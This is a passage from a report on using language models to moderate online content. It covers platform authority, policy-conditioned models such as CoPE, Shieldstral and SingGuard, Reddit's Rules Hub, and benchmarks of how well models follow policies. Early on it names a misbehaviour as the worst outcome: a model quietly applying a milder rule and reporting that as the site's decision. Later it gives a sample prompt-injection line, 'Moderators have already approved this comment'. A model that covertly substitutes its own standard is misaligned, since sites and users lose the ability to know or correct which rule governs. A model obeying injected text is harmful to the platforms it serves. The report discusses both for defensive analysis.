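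Under the order of authority, the site makes the decisions about posts. The provider may refuse to help, but it has no authority to write the site's policy. If it refuses, the model should therefore decline openly and return no verdict, and the site can use human moderators or another model. The worst result would be a model that quietly applied a milder rule and reported the outcome as the site's decision, because neither the site nor its users would know which standard was in force.

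If there are only a few providers and all have the same terms, their refusals amount to a veto over lawful policies. Models that a site can download and run itself weaken that veto. Some people who welcome the veto in this example will regret it in another, which is a reason for providers to publish a short list of the moderation rules they won't apply.

### When a rule protects a government from criticism

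If a country makes it an offence to insult its head of state and a user posts a rude poem about that person, the law comes first, so the platform has to withhold the poem there or accept the legal consequences. It doesn't have to withhold it anywhere else. Kaye reports that companies generally apply legal removals only in the country that requested them and apply removals under their own terms worldwide. A platform that respects human rights would therefore insist on a proper legal demand, limit the removal to that country and tell the user the reason. It would give the model the legal restriction separately, marked with the country where it applies, rather than add a rule against insulting heads of state to its global policy.

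The case is harder when a platform adopts such a rule by choice. Kaye reports that the Chinese search company Baidu prohibited content opposed to the basic principles of China's constitution. An American platform could probably ban criticism of a government too, since *Moody* protects a platform's choices between viewpoints. If the platform publishes the rule and hears appeals, the rule passes at least three of the four tests, and anyone who thinks ownership is enough will say it passes all four. Under the order of authority, the moderator should then apply it.

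That is an uncomfortable result, particularly on a dominant platform that still allows praise of the same government. But the alternative is to rely on the model's own judgment about political speech, and in the Oversight Board's tests, models were more reluctant to criticise repressive governments than free ones. A provider that objects can refuse openly, under published terms. Users, journalists and bodies such as the Board can challenge the rule as a human rights violation, which is easier if the moderator applies it consistently and identifies it accurately.

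### When two countries' laws conflict

If one country forbids a post and another merely permits it, the platform hides the post from viewers in the first country and shows it in the second, provided that the moderator knows where the viewer is.

Kaye's report describes governments that go further, demanding that content be removed worldwide because it breaks one country's law, and warns that the logic of these demands would benefit the most restrictive censors. Suppose 20 countries each ban a different 1 percent of posts. People in each country lose 1 percent if each law applies only at home, but everyone loses 20 percent if every law applies worldwide, and nearly all of those posts would be legal where they live. Kaye would require governments to seek removal separately in each country, through its regular legal process.

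Location doesn't settle which law to follow when two countries' laws cover the same act. One country might order a platform to delete a post for all viewers while another, with a law like the one Texas passed, forbids the platform to delete posts because of their viewpoint. Location also doesn't settle which rules apply when they depend on citizenship. Tencent, which owns WeChat, required Chinese citizens to follow content restrictions modelled on Chinese law or policy "anywhere in the world", so two people in the same foreign city could be subject to different rules.

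Telling a model to put the law first doesn't help when two countries' laws conflict, because the model has no authority to choose between them. Whichever law it follows, the company may face penalties in the other country. People who can take legal advice and answer for the risk should decide which law to follow, and until they have, the moderator should pass the post to them.

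## How a model is built to apply whatever policy it is given

The order of authority is useful only if a model applies the policy that a platform gives it. Getting a model to judge the haircut comment by the civility rule alone is harder than pasting that rule into a prompt, and several developers now train models specifically to apply the policy they are given.

### The policy as an input

A fixed classifier is a function f(x) that takes a post x and returns a verdict or a score. A policy-conditioned model, f(x, P), also takes the policy P. It succeeds when f(x, P) equals V(P, x), the correct verdict under that policy.

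A fixed classifier with the right threshold for each site could judge the haircut comment correctly on all three, but only by luck. If someone posts the same words on the roasting forum under a photo of a person who never asked to be mocked, the classifier gives them the same score, and the comment stays up even though it breaks the forum's rule. A policy-conditioned model given that rule could catch the comment, as long as x includes the fact that the person never asked to be mocked.

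The haircut comment is a policy flip, a post whose correct verdict changes when the policy changes. Policy flips matter because a model can take a policy as input without using it to reach a verdict. In that case f(x, P) is the same for every P, and the site has a fixed classifier without knowing it. Developers disagree about which models count as adaptable. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) lists Google's ShieldGemma as adaptive because its design lets users change the policy, while *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the models with predefined policies.

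### Rewriting guidelines as a prompt

The easiest way to build f(x, P) is policy-as-prompt, writing the policy as instructions to a general-purpose LLM. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a group at Spotify, compares this with training a classifier on annotators' labels. Annotators sometimes misread the guidelines, but these mistakes tend to average out over thousands of labels. Policy-as-prompt has no such labels, so the prompt has to convey the whole policy.

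Guidelines for human moderators can leave a lot unsaid because they share a background and can ask a colleague. A model needs more detail, so the civility site might expand its one-line rule to: "An insult is a negative remark about a person. Remarks about someone's appearance count, even as jokes. Criticism of an argument does not count. Answer 1 if the comment contains an insult and 0 if it does not." The published rule doesn't mention jokes, so whoever wrote the second sentence made a policy decision. Palla and colleagues expect this to happen often, since the engineers who adjust prompts now do part of the policy team's work, usually without training in it.

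It is also hard to tell whether a model interprets the rewritten version the way people interpret the original. The usual check compares the model's verdicts with those of experts, which still requires some labelled posts. In *Does a model follow your rules?* (2026), the notice for a workshop on 27 October, ROOST asked what gets lost when a model receives instructions written for humans. The nonprofit, which maintains open-source safety tools, invited participants to bring one section of rules and three to five examples, and run them through several models to see where the models disagreed.

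Palla and colleagues measured how much the presentation of a policy affects a model's accuracy. Moderators at a music platform had labelled 2,115 requests for playlists, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini assigned requests to one of six categories: hate, harm, self-harm, sexual content, attempts to get round the model's safeguards, or no violation. The researchers kept the meaning of the policy nearly constant and changed its style. The model was most accurate with a version that used bullet points and sections, and least accurate with a wordy version. Putting the same policy in plain text or in data formats such as XML and JSON also changed the accuracy.

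Unlike adding words alone, adding facts and examples to the policy raised average accuracy, though by different amounts in different categories. The civility site would therefore probably gain more from an example about haircuts than from a longer explanation of why civility matters. Order can matter as well. In earlier experiments that the Spotify group cites, performance dropped when the relevant information moved to another position in a long input, and longer inputs could lower performance well before they reached the model's limit. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, so current models may be less sensitive to such changes.

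Two versions of the policy, one with altered punctuation and one with tighter wording, had nearly equal accuracy (0.7890 and 0.7897) but gave different verdicts on some of the same requests, an effect known as predictive multiplicity. A site that compared only the averages would see no reason to prefer either version, yet a change in punctuation could determine whether a particular user's post stays up.

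Palla and colleagues recommend testing several phrasings of a policy before using one, and keeping a "prompt genealogy", a record of every change to the prompt and the reason for it. Without this record, a site that finds an odd removal can't easily tell whether the policy's wording, the model's interpretation or both caused it.

They also worry that platforms will start writing the rules that models handle best. If a model can't distinguish affectionate teasing from abuse, the civility site may drop its exception for teasing, and so may other sites that use the same model. The group compares this to American television in the 1950s and 1960s, when a shared code made local stations more alike.

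### Training a model to depend on the policy

A better prompt leaves the model unchanged, but developers can also train the model so that it can't do well without using the policy. CoPE, Shieldstral and SingGuard all do this by showing a model the same content with different correct answers, but each represents a policy differently.

| Model | Input | Training signal | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPE | One written policy and one text | The same text has opposite labels under different policies | 0 or 1 |
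| Shieldstral | A yes/no question, an instruction on strictness, and text or an image | The same content gets "yes" to one question and "no" to a similar one | A score from 0 to 1 |
| SingGuard | A list of active rules and a conversation, with or without images | The label changes when someone edits the rules | Safe or unsafe, the rule broken, and optional reasoning |

A model trained on only one hate speech policy can learn what hate speech usually looks like and ignore the policy's text. To prevent this, Chakrabarti and colleagues at Zentropi trained CoPE with what they call contradictory example training. Each training item consists of a policy, a post and the label that the policy requires. If the haircut comment appeared under both a strict policy and a lenient one, it would have opposite labels, and the model could not get both right without using the policy.

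The method fails if the policies are vague, because the model can then guess from ordinary ideas of what is offensive. To find vague wording, the researchers drafted a policy and had Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus paraphrase it. A labelling tool built on GPT-4 applied both versions to the same posts. People reviewed only the posts whose labels differed, revised the policy, and repeated the process until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9. For each of seven subjects, the researchers also wrote four stricter or looser versions of the original policy. For some subjects they also made smaller edits, such as removing one group from the list of protected groups.

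The resulting model, CoPE, has 9 billion parameters and is small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. On posts and policy variations that the researchers had kept out of training, its F1 for hate speech was 0.91, compared with 0.87 for GPT-4o, a much larger general model from 2024. For incivility, CoPE scored 0.90 and GPT-4o scored 0.75. CoPE's lowest score was 0.73, for harassment, but GPT-4o scored 0.30 there because it missed 83 percent of the violations.

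Most of these tests used policies that came from the same process as the training policies, so they are weaker evidence of how well CoPE applies a policy that a site wrote without Zentropi's help. On Ethos, an outside hate speech dataset, CoPE and GPT-4o both scored 0.84, and Llama Guard 3, which uses its own fixed categories, scored 0.83. Since a fixed classifier did nearly as well, Ethos contains few policy flips, or at least few that affect the score.

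Chakrabarti and colleagues also left out rules that require outside information or a judgment about the author's intentions. This excludes rules like the roasting forum's on consent and the harassment-only site's on repeated hostility, but not the civility rule, once someone has decided how it treats jokes.

**Shieldstral.** This 3-billion-parameter model, built on a small model from Mistral, turns each rule into a question. The civility site could ask, "Does this comment insult another person?" The model assigns a number to each possible answer, z_yes and z_no, and converts the two into a score:

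s = exp(z_yes) ÷ (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If the numbers are equal, the score is 0.5. If z_yes is larger by 1, the score is about 0.73, which counts as a "yes" at the standard threshold of 0.5.

Calvi and colleagues trained the model on about 54 million examples. Most came from public datasets with incompatible categories, which the question format let them combine. For 4.4 million others, an LLM rewrote a harmless text so that it fell into one category of harm but not a neighbouring one, then wrote a question about each category. The correct answer was "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, so the model could not get both right just by noticing that the text was harmful.

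On a test with newly designed categories, Shieldstral reached an F1 of 0.913. In a separate comparison, a version trained only on the public datasets scored 0.61, and adding the rewritten texts raised that to 0.84. The test mostly measures whether a model can tell one type of harm from another, such as physical violence from kidnapping, but following a policy also requires applying its exceptions. The roasting forum could put its exception into the question ("Does this comment mock someone who did not ask for it?"), but a site with ten exceptions would need a very long question, or several questions and its own method of combining the answers.

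*SingGuard* (Ant Group's SingGuard Team, 2026) writes the task as f(x, P) → (y, z, c), where x is the content and P is a list of rules. The verdict y is "safe" or "unsafe", z is an optional chain of reasoning, and c is the title of the rule that the content broke. Because c must come from the list, the model can't justify a verdict with a rule that the operator never supplied. Harmful content that no active rule covers may be labeled "safe". This suits a platform that wants its own policy applied, but it leaves the platform responsible for any harmful content its rules don't cover.

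To create training data, the team edited rules by widening or narrowing them, adding exemptions, or changing what evidence or intent they required, then worked out the correct label again. For instance, exempting jokes from the civility site's rule would change the haircut comment's label from unsafe to safe. Only some edits changed the label, so the model couldn't learn to reverse its verdict whenever it saw an unfamiliar rule.

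When SingGuard reasons at length, it checks the rules one at a time and marks each as hit, not hit or not applicable. But it gives a first verdict before this reasoning, and the team found that the reasoning could defend that verdict instead of checking it. They therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers and training favours the better ones. This stage rewards the final answer and excludes the first verdict from the update, which makes it easier for the reasoning to reach a different conclusion. The problem matters for any site that shows users a model's reasons, because a fluent explanation may have played no part in the decision.

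In the team's tests with changing rules, SingGuard with full reasoning had an accuracy of 0.7415, compared with 0.6465 for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model. SingGuard was still wrong about one time in four, even though it was trained specifically to apply changing rules. The team designed it for images and conversations with AI assistants, so its accuracy may differ on comment sections. These figures also can't show how it ranks against CoPE or Shieldstral, because each group used its own test.

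**gpt-oss-safeguard** is OpenAI's policy-conditioned model, which sites can download and run themselves. In the test of new categories by Calvi and colleagues, the 20-billion-parameter version scored 0.941, ahead of their own model. They credit its size, a separate policy prompt for each category, and its ability to break an unfamiliar policy into more familiar parts. It is slower than Shieldstral because it writes a long passage of reasoning, while Shieldstral produces a single word. The delay would be noticeable in a live chat, though perhaps not on a small forum.

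### Decision models

A decision model returns typed choices or probabilities instead of text. "Typed" means that the caller fixes the form of the answer in advance, such as yes or no, one item from a list, or a point on a scale. Vitund's documentation, *cox-1-3b*, describes one such model that calculates a probability for every option of every question in one pass. For the haircut comment, a site could ask whether it is an insult, which rule it breaks and how serious it is from 1 to 5. The model could get all three answers wrong, but they would still be in the form the site specified.

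CoPE and Shieldstral already worked much like this. The name became common after the company TypeSafe announced Jev, a general-purpose decision model, on 15 September 2026. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, Jev can select among options, score something against a rubric, or estimate whether a statement is true. Technopolis News' *Decision models go mainstream, from Azure to a two-person startup* (2026) reports that by October, decision models accounted for more than a quarter of AI requests on the cloud company Vercel's routing service. That figure covers all uses, and moderation may be a small part of it.

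Musubi, a moderation software company, released a decision model for moderation in October. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) describe PolicyLM-1.7B in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, a joint announcement by ROOST and Musubi. They say the model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, reads a site's policy and returns a score from 0 to 1 for several categories at once. They also say it is fast enough for live chat, where generative models can take seconds per check and sites have long relied on fixed classifiers.

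A model this small may not follow a policy's details closely. Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B*, the documentation for an earlier and smaller version, warns that the model decides "mostly from the content itself" and that editing one rule does not reliably change the verdict. If the civility site added an exemption for jokes, that version might still flag the haircut comment. PolicyLM-1.7B may well be better, but its launch announcement reports no test of such edits.

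The same documentation gives two thresholds for custom policies. The balanced setting flags anything that scores above 0.115, and the setting that reduces false alarms flags anything above 0.435, so a haircut comment with a score of 0.2 would be flagged under the first but not the second. Baseten advises sending flagged posts for review instead of acting on them automatically.

Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026), which introduces a decision model based on CoPE, explains that when a model answers several questions from one prompt, its verdict on one policy can affect its verdict on another. A "yes" to whether the haircut comment is an insult might make a "yes" to harassment more likely. Asking each question separately avoids this, but the cost of running the model rises with every policy. Zentropi trained the new model to keep its answers independent, but still suggests that sites repeat uncertain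 decisions one at a time before taking drastic action. The company reports that the new model scored 0.766 on its own test of policy-following, up from 0.634 for the previous text model.

Decision models can categorize a post, but they can't explain why it belongs in that category. This matters little for spam. In the hard cases Huang describes, where acceptance depends on the quality of the reasons, a site would need a reasoning model or a person. The guide that accompanies PolicyLM covers this kind of arrangement, including when to pass a decision from a small model to a larger one.

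### What moderators configure on Reddit

Reddit is a natural place to use policy-conditioned models because it has more than 100,000 communities, many with their own rules. In *Asking For It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2025) used moderators' past decisions on Reddit and Lemmy, a non-commercial alternative, to train small models that take a comment and all of a community's rules and pick the rule that best applies. The models outperformed earlier systems even in communities that were not in the training data, though they did less well there than in communities that were.

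Such training teaches a model how moderators enforce their rules, which may differ from what the rules require. The researchers drew their acceptable comments from those that moderators had not removed. If moderators on the civility site had always let haircut jokes pass, those jokes would appear in the data as acceptable. Insults that no moderator saw would also appear as acceptable.

Reddit's own tool, Rules Hub, uses LLMs to judge whether a post or comment matches the intent of a community's rule (The Next Web, *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent*, 2026). Reddit's older tool, Automod, usually looks for words or patterns that moderators have listed. To catch the haircut comment, Automod might need a filter for "barber", which would also catch somebody recommending a barber.

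Moderators write the rules and choose which ones Rules Hub enforces. Social Media Today reports that they also decide, for each rule, whether the system queues a suspected violation for review, filters it or removes it automatically. Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) reports that moderators can test a rule on older posts before turning it on, and can later read logs that show why the system acted. Testing on older posts is particularly useful because moderators can see how the model interprets their wording before its mistakes affect new posts.

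CoPE aims to apply the plain meaning of a rule's text, which is different from enforcing the rule's intent. Enforcing intent helps when the wording leads to an unintended result, as it did when Facebook removed the "cowardly bot" comment. But the model then has to infer what the moderators meant, and a rule as short as "Be civil" gives it little information.

Reddit tested Rules Hub in about 700 communities before opening it to all newly created ones in August 2026, and said a wider release would follow later that year. Some moderators were unconvinced, including one quoted by ZURB who wrote that "Automod is load bearing" and complained that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their community's eight rules. One moderator's experience doesn't show how common the problem is, but some communities have rules that a model couldn't enforce from a comment's text. For example, checking a rule about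 who can take part may require the account's age or history, and a more capable model wouldn't help without that information.

Android Authority reports that Reddit does not consider Rules Hub ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. Reddit has also said it will keep current enforcement in place until it has tested the replacements with moderators.

### Whose instructions come first

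Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, object to policy-as-prompt even when the policy is well written. A general-purpose LLM receives instructions in layers, which they call a prompt stack. The model's developer has the top layer, with the businesses that build on the model and their users below. A lower layer should never override a higher one. The civility site's policy is therefore only one instruction in the stack, even if the site thinks of it as a rule, and the site didn't write the layers above it and may not be able to see them.

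They conclude that a prompt cannot guarantee how a moderator will behave. The layers may conflict, the model may misread sarcasm or context, and a user may write a post that manipulates it. Their paper is a short argument based on earlier research, with no new experiment, so it doesn't show how often a provider's instructions change a moderation verdict. Those instructions probably never change the verdict on most haircut jokes. Conflict is more likely over subjects that providers treat cautiously, as with the religious site's membership rule.

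Ranking instructions also helps protect platforms against prompt injection, in which a user tries to pass off part of the content as an instruction. For example, a user might add "Moderators have already approved this comment" to an insult. The hierarchy that places the provider above the site also places the site above the people it moderates, so a model that ranks instructions properly should give the site's policy priority over anything in the post. The protection is imperfect, and Neumann and colleagues cite prompt injection as one reason they distrust the method.

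A site can avoid the provider's layer of instructions by running a downloadable model such as CoPE or gpt-oss-safeguard on its own machines. The model then stays the same until the site replaces it, whereas Jigsaw could retrain Perspective without telling anyone. But controlling the prompt doesn't let the site remove the effects of the developer's training choices. PolicyLM-1B has almost no hierarchy of prompts, yet according to its documentation, it may still not respond to an edited rule.

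Chakrabarti and colleagues agree that prompting is not enough, and their remedy is to train models on contradictory policies. This partly answers the objection because it weakens the default that competes with the site's policy, but SingGuard's errors show that it doesn't guarantee the model will follow that policy.

Human moderators don't guarantee correct verdicts either, and Chakrabarti and colleagues point out how hard it is to coordinate the decisions of hundreds or thousands of them. Still, if five of a site's 50 moderators misread the exemption for jokes, most jokes will get the right verdict, and the disagreement may alert somebody. If the site's only model misreads it, every joke may get the wrong verdict, with no disagreement to reveal the mistake. The site can accept a moderator without a guarantee, but it needs to test the model on the site's policy and test it again whenever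 the model or the policy changes.

Testing won't settle the objections about how a community governs itself. Neumann and colleagues argue that volunteers who stop judging posts lose the knowledge they need to revise the rules, and may rewrite those rules to suit the model. Some may also hide the prompt to make evasion harder, and members would then be governed by a text they can't read. Rules Hub's previews and logs keep moderators somewhat involved, though reading a log takes less thought than deciding a case.

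Finally, the group argues that an LLM can't take responsibility for a decision, so it should only assist people or supplement their deliberations. Rules Hub goes further by allowing automatic removal. A Reddit moderator who turns that setting on can still answer for the result, provided users know whom to ask and the moderator can reverse it.

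## How well models apply the policy they are given

A site that gives an LLM moderator its policy needs to know how often the model's verdicts will follow that policy. Some verdicts would be the same without the policy, because the model's default already agrees with it. How much a site can rely on this agreement depends on how much defaults vary.

### Seven moderators with no policy in common

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, ran the same sentences through seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, Perspective API, and four general models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). They built the sentences from a template. Each hateful sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and added a hostile phrase, and most ended with a call to exclude or harm the group. There were 958,500 hateful sentences and almost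 380,000 positive and neutral ones. They gave the general models no definition of hate speech, to see which definition each model already applied.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. For 98 of the 125 groups, the seven systems' scores had a standard deviation above 0.2. These figures somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because the scores don't all measure the same thing. Perspective's score measures toxicity, for example, while the moderation services' scores measure confidence that a sentence breaks a rule. The services also flag sentences at different scores, about 0.63 for Mistral's and about 0.40 for OpenAI's.

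The disagreement depends partly on which group a sentence attacks. OpenAI's service gave hateful sentences about Christians an average score of 0.814, higher than DeepSeek's 0.711. For the same phrases about "woke people", OpenAI's service averaged 0.417, lower than DeepSeek's 0.646. Adding a fixed amount to all of one system's scores would narrow the gap for one group but widen it for the other.

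The systems also disagreed about what makes a sentence hateful. Mistral's service gave positive sentences about white nationalists and Ku Klux Klan members hate scores above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave them 0.03 or less. When a sentence praised Black people but used a slur for them, Claude's scores were at least 0.855 and OpenAI's service's were at most 0.142. A platform that bans slurs outright would want Claude's result and one that bans only hostility might prefer OpenAI's, but a platform that supplies no policy gets whatever result its vendor's model produces.

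These systems are old, and template sentences are cruder than most real abuse, so the exact scores are weak evidence of how well current models moderate real posts.

### Bluesky's policy, one layer at a time

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* tests newer models on real posts and gives them a policy to apply. Its benchmark, ModerationBench, contains four sets of 1,000 posts from the social network Bluesky.

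| Set | How the researchers chose the posts | Share they judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Random | At random from everything posted between March and December 2025 | 2.7% |
| Moderated | Posts that Bluesky had labelled, balanced across nine labels | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | Unlabelled posts that most resembled the moderated ones | 34.6% |
| Safe | Posts by verified news, science, government and similar accounts | 0% |

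Two of the researchers labelled every post using Bluesky's published definitions, with a kappa of 0.813.

The models received the policy in up to three parts. The labels (242 words) define each type of harm in a sentence or so. The rationale (1,574 words) is Bluesky's community guidelines, which explain the principles behind the labels and list protected kinds of expression. The details (1,198 words) list what each label covers and exempts. Bluesky doesn't publish its instructions to human moderators, so the researchers compiled the details from other documents with Claude Sonnet's help. Their main source was the documentation of Hive, the company whose image classifier Bluesky uses. The benchmark therefore measures how well models follow a reconstruction of Bluesky's policy.

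With all three parts, the models scored as follows on the random posts.

| Moderator | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The random set contains fewer than 30 unsafe posts. Bluesky's system found only about three of them, but everything it flagged was unsafe. Gemini found two thirds of them, and nearly half of its flags were mistakes. Gemini would be much more useful for choosing posts for people to review, whereas a site that removes posts automatically might prefer Bluesky's system because it flagged no safe posts. With so few unsafe posts, finding one more or one fewer changes recall by about four percentage points, and the order of the models could easily change with another sample.

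The models differ less on the other sets. On the moderated posts, all four had an F1 of 0.92, and Bluesky's system had 0.91. On the near-moderated posts, the four scored between 0.77 and 0.83. Bluesky's system scored zero there, but only because the researchers chose posts it hadn't labelled. None of the four models flagged any of the safe posts.

When the models had only the labels, they flagged far more random posts than the annotators did. Adding the details roughly halved the flagging and raised F1 by up to 25 percent, probably because the details contain many of the exceptions. For instance, Bluesky's label for rudeness covers crude language and disrespectful comments, but the details allow swearing at a situation if it doesn't attack anyone. With only the one-line definition, the models apparently used a default stricter than Bluesky's policy. The civility site's rule is just as short,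 so its moderator would probably be too strict as well.

### Two readings of the same policy

Even with the full policy, Gemma and Qwen labeled some of the moderated posts differently. The researchers asked each model to explain its verdicts briefly and quote the parts of the policy that supported them. Both models relied on a small part of the text, and each quoted only about half of the 177 rules. They tended to quote the same rules when they agreed on a label, but their quotations differed much more when they disagreed. On posts that Gemma called rude and Qwen called safe, Gemma more often quoted the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions to it.

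One post read, "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie." Gemma labelled it a threat, quoting the policy's ban on promoting violence, while Qwen labelled it safe, quoting its allowance for provocative political commentary. Both passages arguably apply.

The models supplied these quotations after giving their verdicts, so the quotations may be rationalizations, like the reasoning that SingGuard's developers had to correct. But they show that the text contained support for either verdict.

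Two of the researchers then reviewed the posts on which the models disagreed and judged which model had made the better decision. The kappa for these judgments was 0.27. It measures the researchers' agreement about which model did better, not about the labels themselves, and it covers only these disputed posts, which are likely to be the hardest ones. When one model called a post rude and the other called it safe, the researchers agreed on the better decision only 40 percent of the time. The policy doesn't seem to settle many of these cases, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may be reasonable readings of it.

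### Guard models against general models

Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta, had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts when it used its own categories, though this comparison is a little unfair because those categories are not Bluesky's. With Bluesky's policy, it scored 0.24, while Llama 4 Scout, the general model from which Meta made it, scored 0.44. On the moderated and near-moderated posts, Llama Guard often failed to flag targeted insults that Bluesky's definition of rudeness plainly covers. It was trained on one fixed set of harms and seems to keep partly relying on them even when given a different policy.

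Training a model on changing policies is supposed to prevent this, but Shieldstral, which was trained this way, scored only 0.13, compared with 0.35 for a general model from Mistral. Shieldstral found 96 percent of the unsafe posts but also flagged a third of random posts.

The way the researchers ran Shieldstral may account for many of the false alarms. They asked it ten questions about each post, one for each kind of harm, and flagged the post if any answer passed the threshold. If each question wrongly flagged 4 percent of harmless posts, and the mistakes were independent, the ten questions together would flag about a third of harmless posts.

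Comparison with the F1 of 0.913 that Shieldstral's developers reported also makes the result look worse than it is, because F1 falls when violations are rare. If half the posts in the random set had been unsafe, the same hit and false-alarm rates would have given Shieldstral an F1 of about 0.84. A small site could see a lower F1 than a developer's headline score suggests, since most of its posts will be harmless.

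### Reddit's local rules

Bluesky has one policy for the whole service, but on Reddit a model has to apply different rules in each community. For *PluRule*, Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026) built a test from 13,371 violations in 1,989 Reddit communities. They collected comments in which moderators had told users which rule they had broken, and used software to match each one to the community's list of rules. They then paired every violation with a comment from the same discussion to which no moderator had replied. The model is given the community's rules and either chooses the broken one or answers "No rules broken". Half of the comments count as compliant, so a model that always gave that answer would score 50 percent.

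GPT-5.2 scored about 58 percent. It chose the right rule for 43 percent of the violations and cleared 73 percent of the compliant comments. Showing it the discussion, the original post and any images along with the comment raised its accuracy by less than three percentage points.

Accuracy was 69 percent for civility rules and 63 percent for rules on self-promotion, but 44 percent for relevance and 43 percent for low-effort comments. Kachwala and colleagues suggest that models are better at rules found everywhere. A model could apply a civility rule largely from its general idea of harm, but it could not infer from that idea that a forum for Santa Monica redirects questions about Venice.

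This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Across all 27 kinds of rule, accuracy was only weakly related to how common the rule was. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026), which ran the same test on other models, lists only 33 pairs of test comments for relevance and 21 for low effort. With so few pairs, neither score is clearly below 50 percent.

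### Overlapping rules and silent moderators

PluRule accepts only one answer per comment, although a comment can break several rules. On the Santa Monica forum, one user told another, "You must work for Dell," and called Dell a "right wing a-hole". The accepted answer was the rule against accusing people of being paid shills. GPT-5.2 chose the rule on respecting other users and got no credit. Its reasoning was poor because it relied on the insult to Dell, who was not part of the discussion. But its answer is defensible, because an unfounded accusation against another user can also be disrespectful.

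Mazzoni and Failla tested Jev, the general-purpose decision model, on the six communities with the most data. Given the written rules, Jev detected 60 percent of the violations but chose the accepted rule for only 37 percent. Some of its other choices were wrong, and some may have been rules that overlap with the accepted one. Choosing the accepted rule matters more to a site that tells users which rule they broke than to one that only needs to find comments for review.

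The comments counted as compliant are ones that moderators didn't act on, but some may have broken a rule without a moderator seeing them. When several comments could serve as the compliant half of a pair, Kachwala and colleagues also favoured those with fewer votes, and users may have voted some of these down because they broke a rule. A model that recognised such a violation would lose credit.

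The listed rules may differ from the ones the moderators were applying, because the moderators wrote their comments no later than early 2023 and the lists date from November 2025. Three of the researchers checked 100 matches by hand and found 96 percent accurate. They were checking whether the software picked the rule the moderator meant, not whether the moderator was right to apply it.

These problems probably make models look worse than they are, though a great many items would have to be faulty to explain a score as low as 58 percent. The even split between violations and compliant comments makes models look better than they are. In a community where 100 of every 1,000 comments break a rule, GPT-5.2 would, at the same rates, choose the right rule for 43 of the violations and wrongly flag about 240 harmless comments. It might do better in practice, because most harmless comments are less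 similar to violations than the ones in PluRule.

GPT-5.2 is several releases old. The newer results come from Jev, which shows the same weakness in a different form.

| Moderator on PluRule's test set | Accuracy | Violations given the right rule | Compliant comments cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "No rules broken" | 50.0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, full context | 57.6% | 42.6% | 72.7% |
| Jev, written rules only | 48.4% | 35.3% | 61.4% |
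| Jev, written rules and precedents | 53.6% | 43.9% | 63.2% |
| Jev, precedents only | 58.3% | 26.5% | 90.0% |

Jev has the highest accuracy in the table when it is given only precedents, mostly because it answers "No rules broken" so often. It also had less context than GPT-5.2. Today's leading general models may do much better than either, but these results can't show by how much.

### Written rules and precedents

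Mazzoni and Failla wanted to separate what a model learns from written rules from what it learns from precedents. In their main comparison, the model first saw only the written rules, then saw the rules and the five earlier decisions most similar to the new case. It could choose any of the rules both times. Giving it precedents alone would have made the comparison unfair, because it could then have chosen only among the rules that appear in those precedents, and a shorter list makes the choice easier.

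They ran this comparison on PluRule's six largest communities, on its full test set, and on HateModerate, which sorts sentences under 41 parts of Facebook's hate speech policy. They also tested Laya, an open-source alternative to Jev. The changes are in percentage points of exact accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only if it picks the right rule or correctly finds that no rule was broken.

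| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and precedents | Jev's change | Laya's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PluRule, six largest communities | 52.7% | 65.1% | +12.35 | −1.4 |
| PluRule, test set | 48.4% | 53.6% | +5.20 | +1.4 |
| HateModerate | 29.4% | 51.6% | +22.20 | +9.3 |

Jev gained in all three tests. Laya lost a little in the first and gained a little in the second. It gained more on HateModerate, but only rose from 6.2 to 15.5 percent, so precedents don't help every model that can read them.

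Jev probably gained less on the full test set because many communities had no precedents. The researchers took precedents only from the same community and only from PluRule's training data, which covers 861 of the 1,989 communities. A new site would also have no precedents until it had made some decisions.

Precedents can help a model even when it isn't given the policy. In one version of the HateModerate test, Mazzoni and Failla removed the written rules and replaced the policies' names with arbitrary codes. Jev could then only compare the new sentence with earlier ones and copy a code, yet it got 52.5 percent right, slightly more than with the full policy and the same number of precedents. Much of its gain from precedents may therefore come from matching similar cases rather than from understanding the rules better.

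That is fine as long as the old decisions were right and the policy stays the same. If the civility site amended its rule to allow jokes about appearance, its old removals of haircut jokes would still be precedents for removing them. The site would have to correct its precedents as well as its policy. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a system in which the operator changes the policy by editing a library of earlier cases. The moderator decides new cases by a vote among similar ones, so the change requires no retraining or new prompt. The paper's test data contains 50,000 posts, 10,000 of which change label when the policy changes. The model does not have to interpret an edited rule, but someone still has to interpret it when relabelling the cases.

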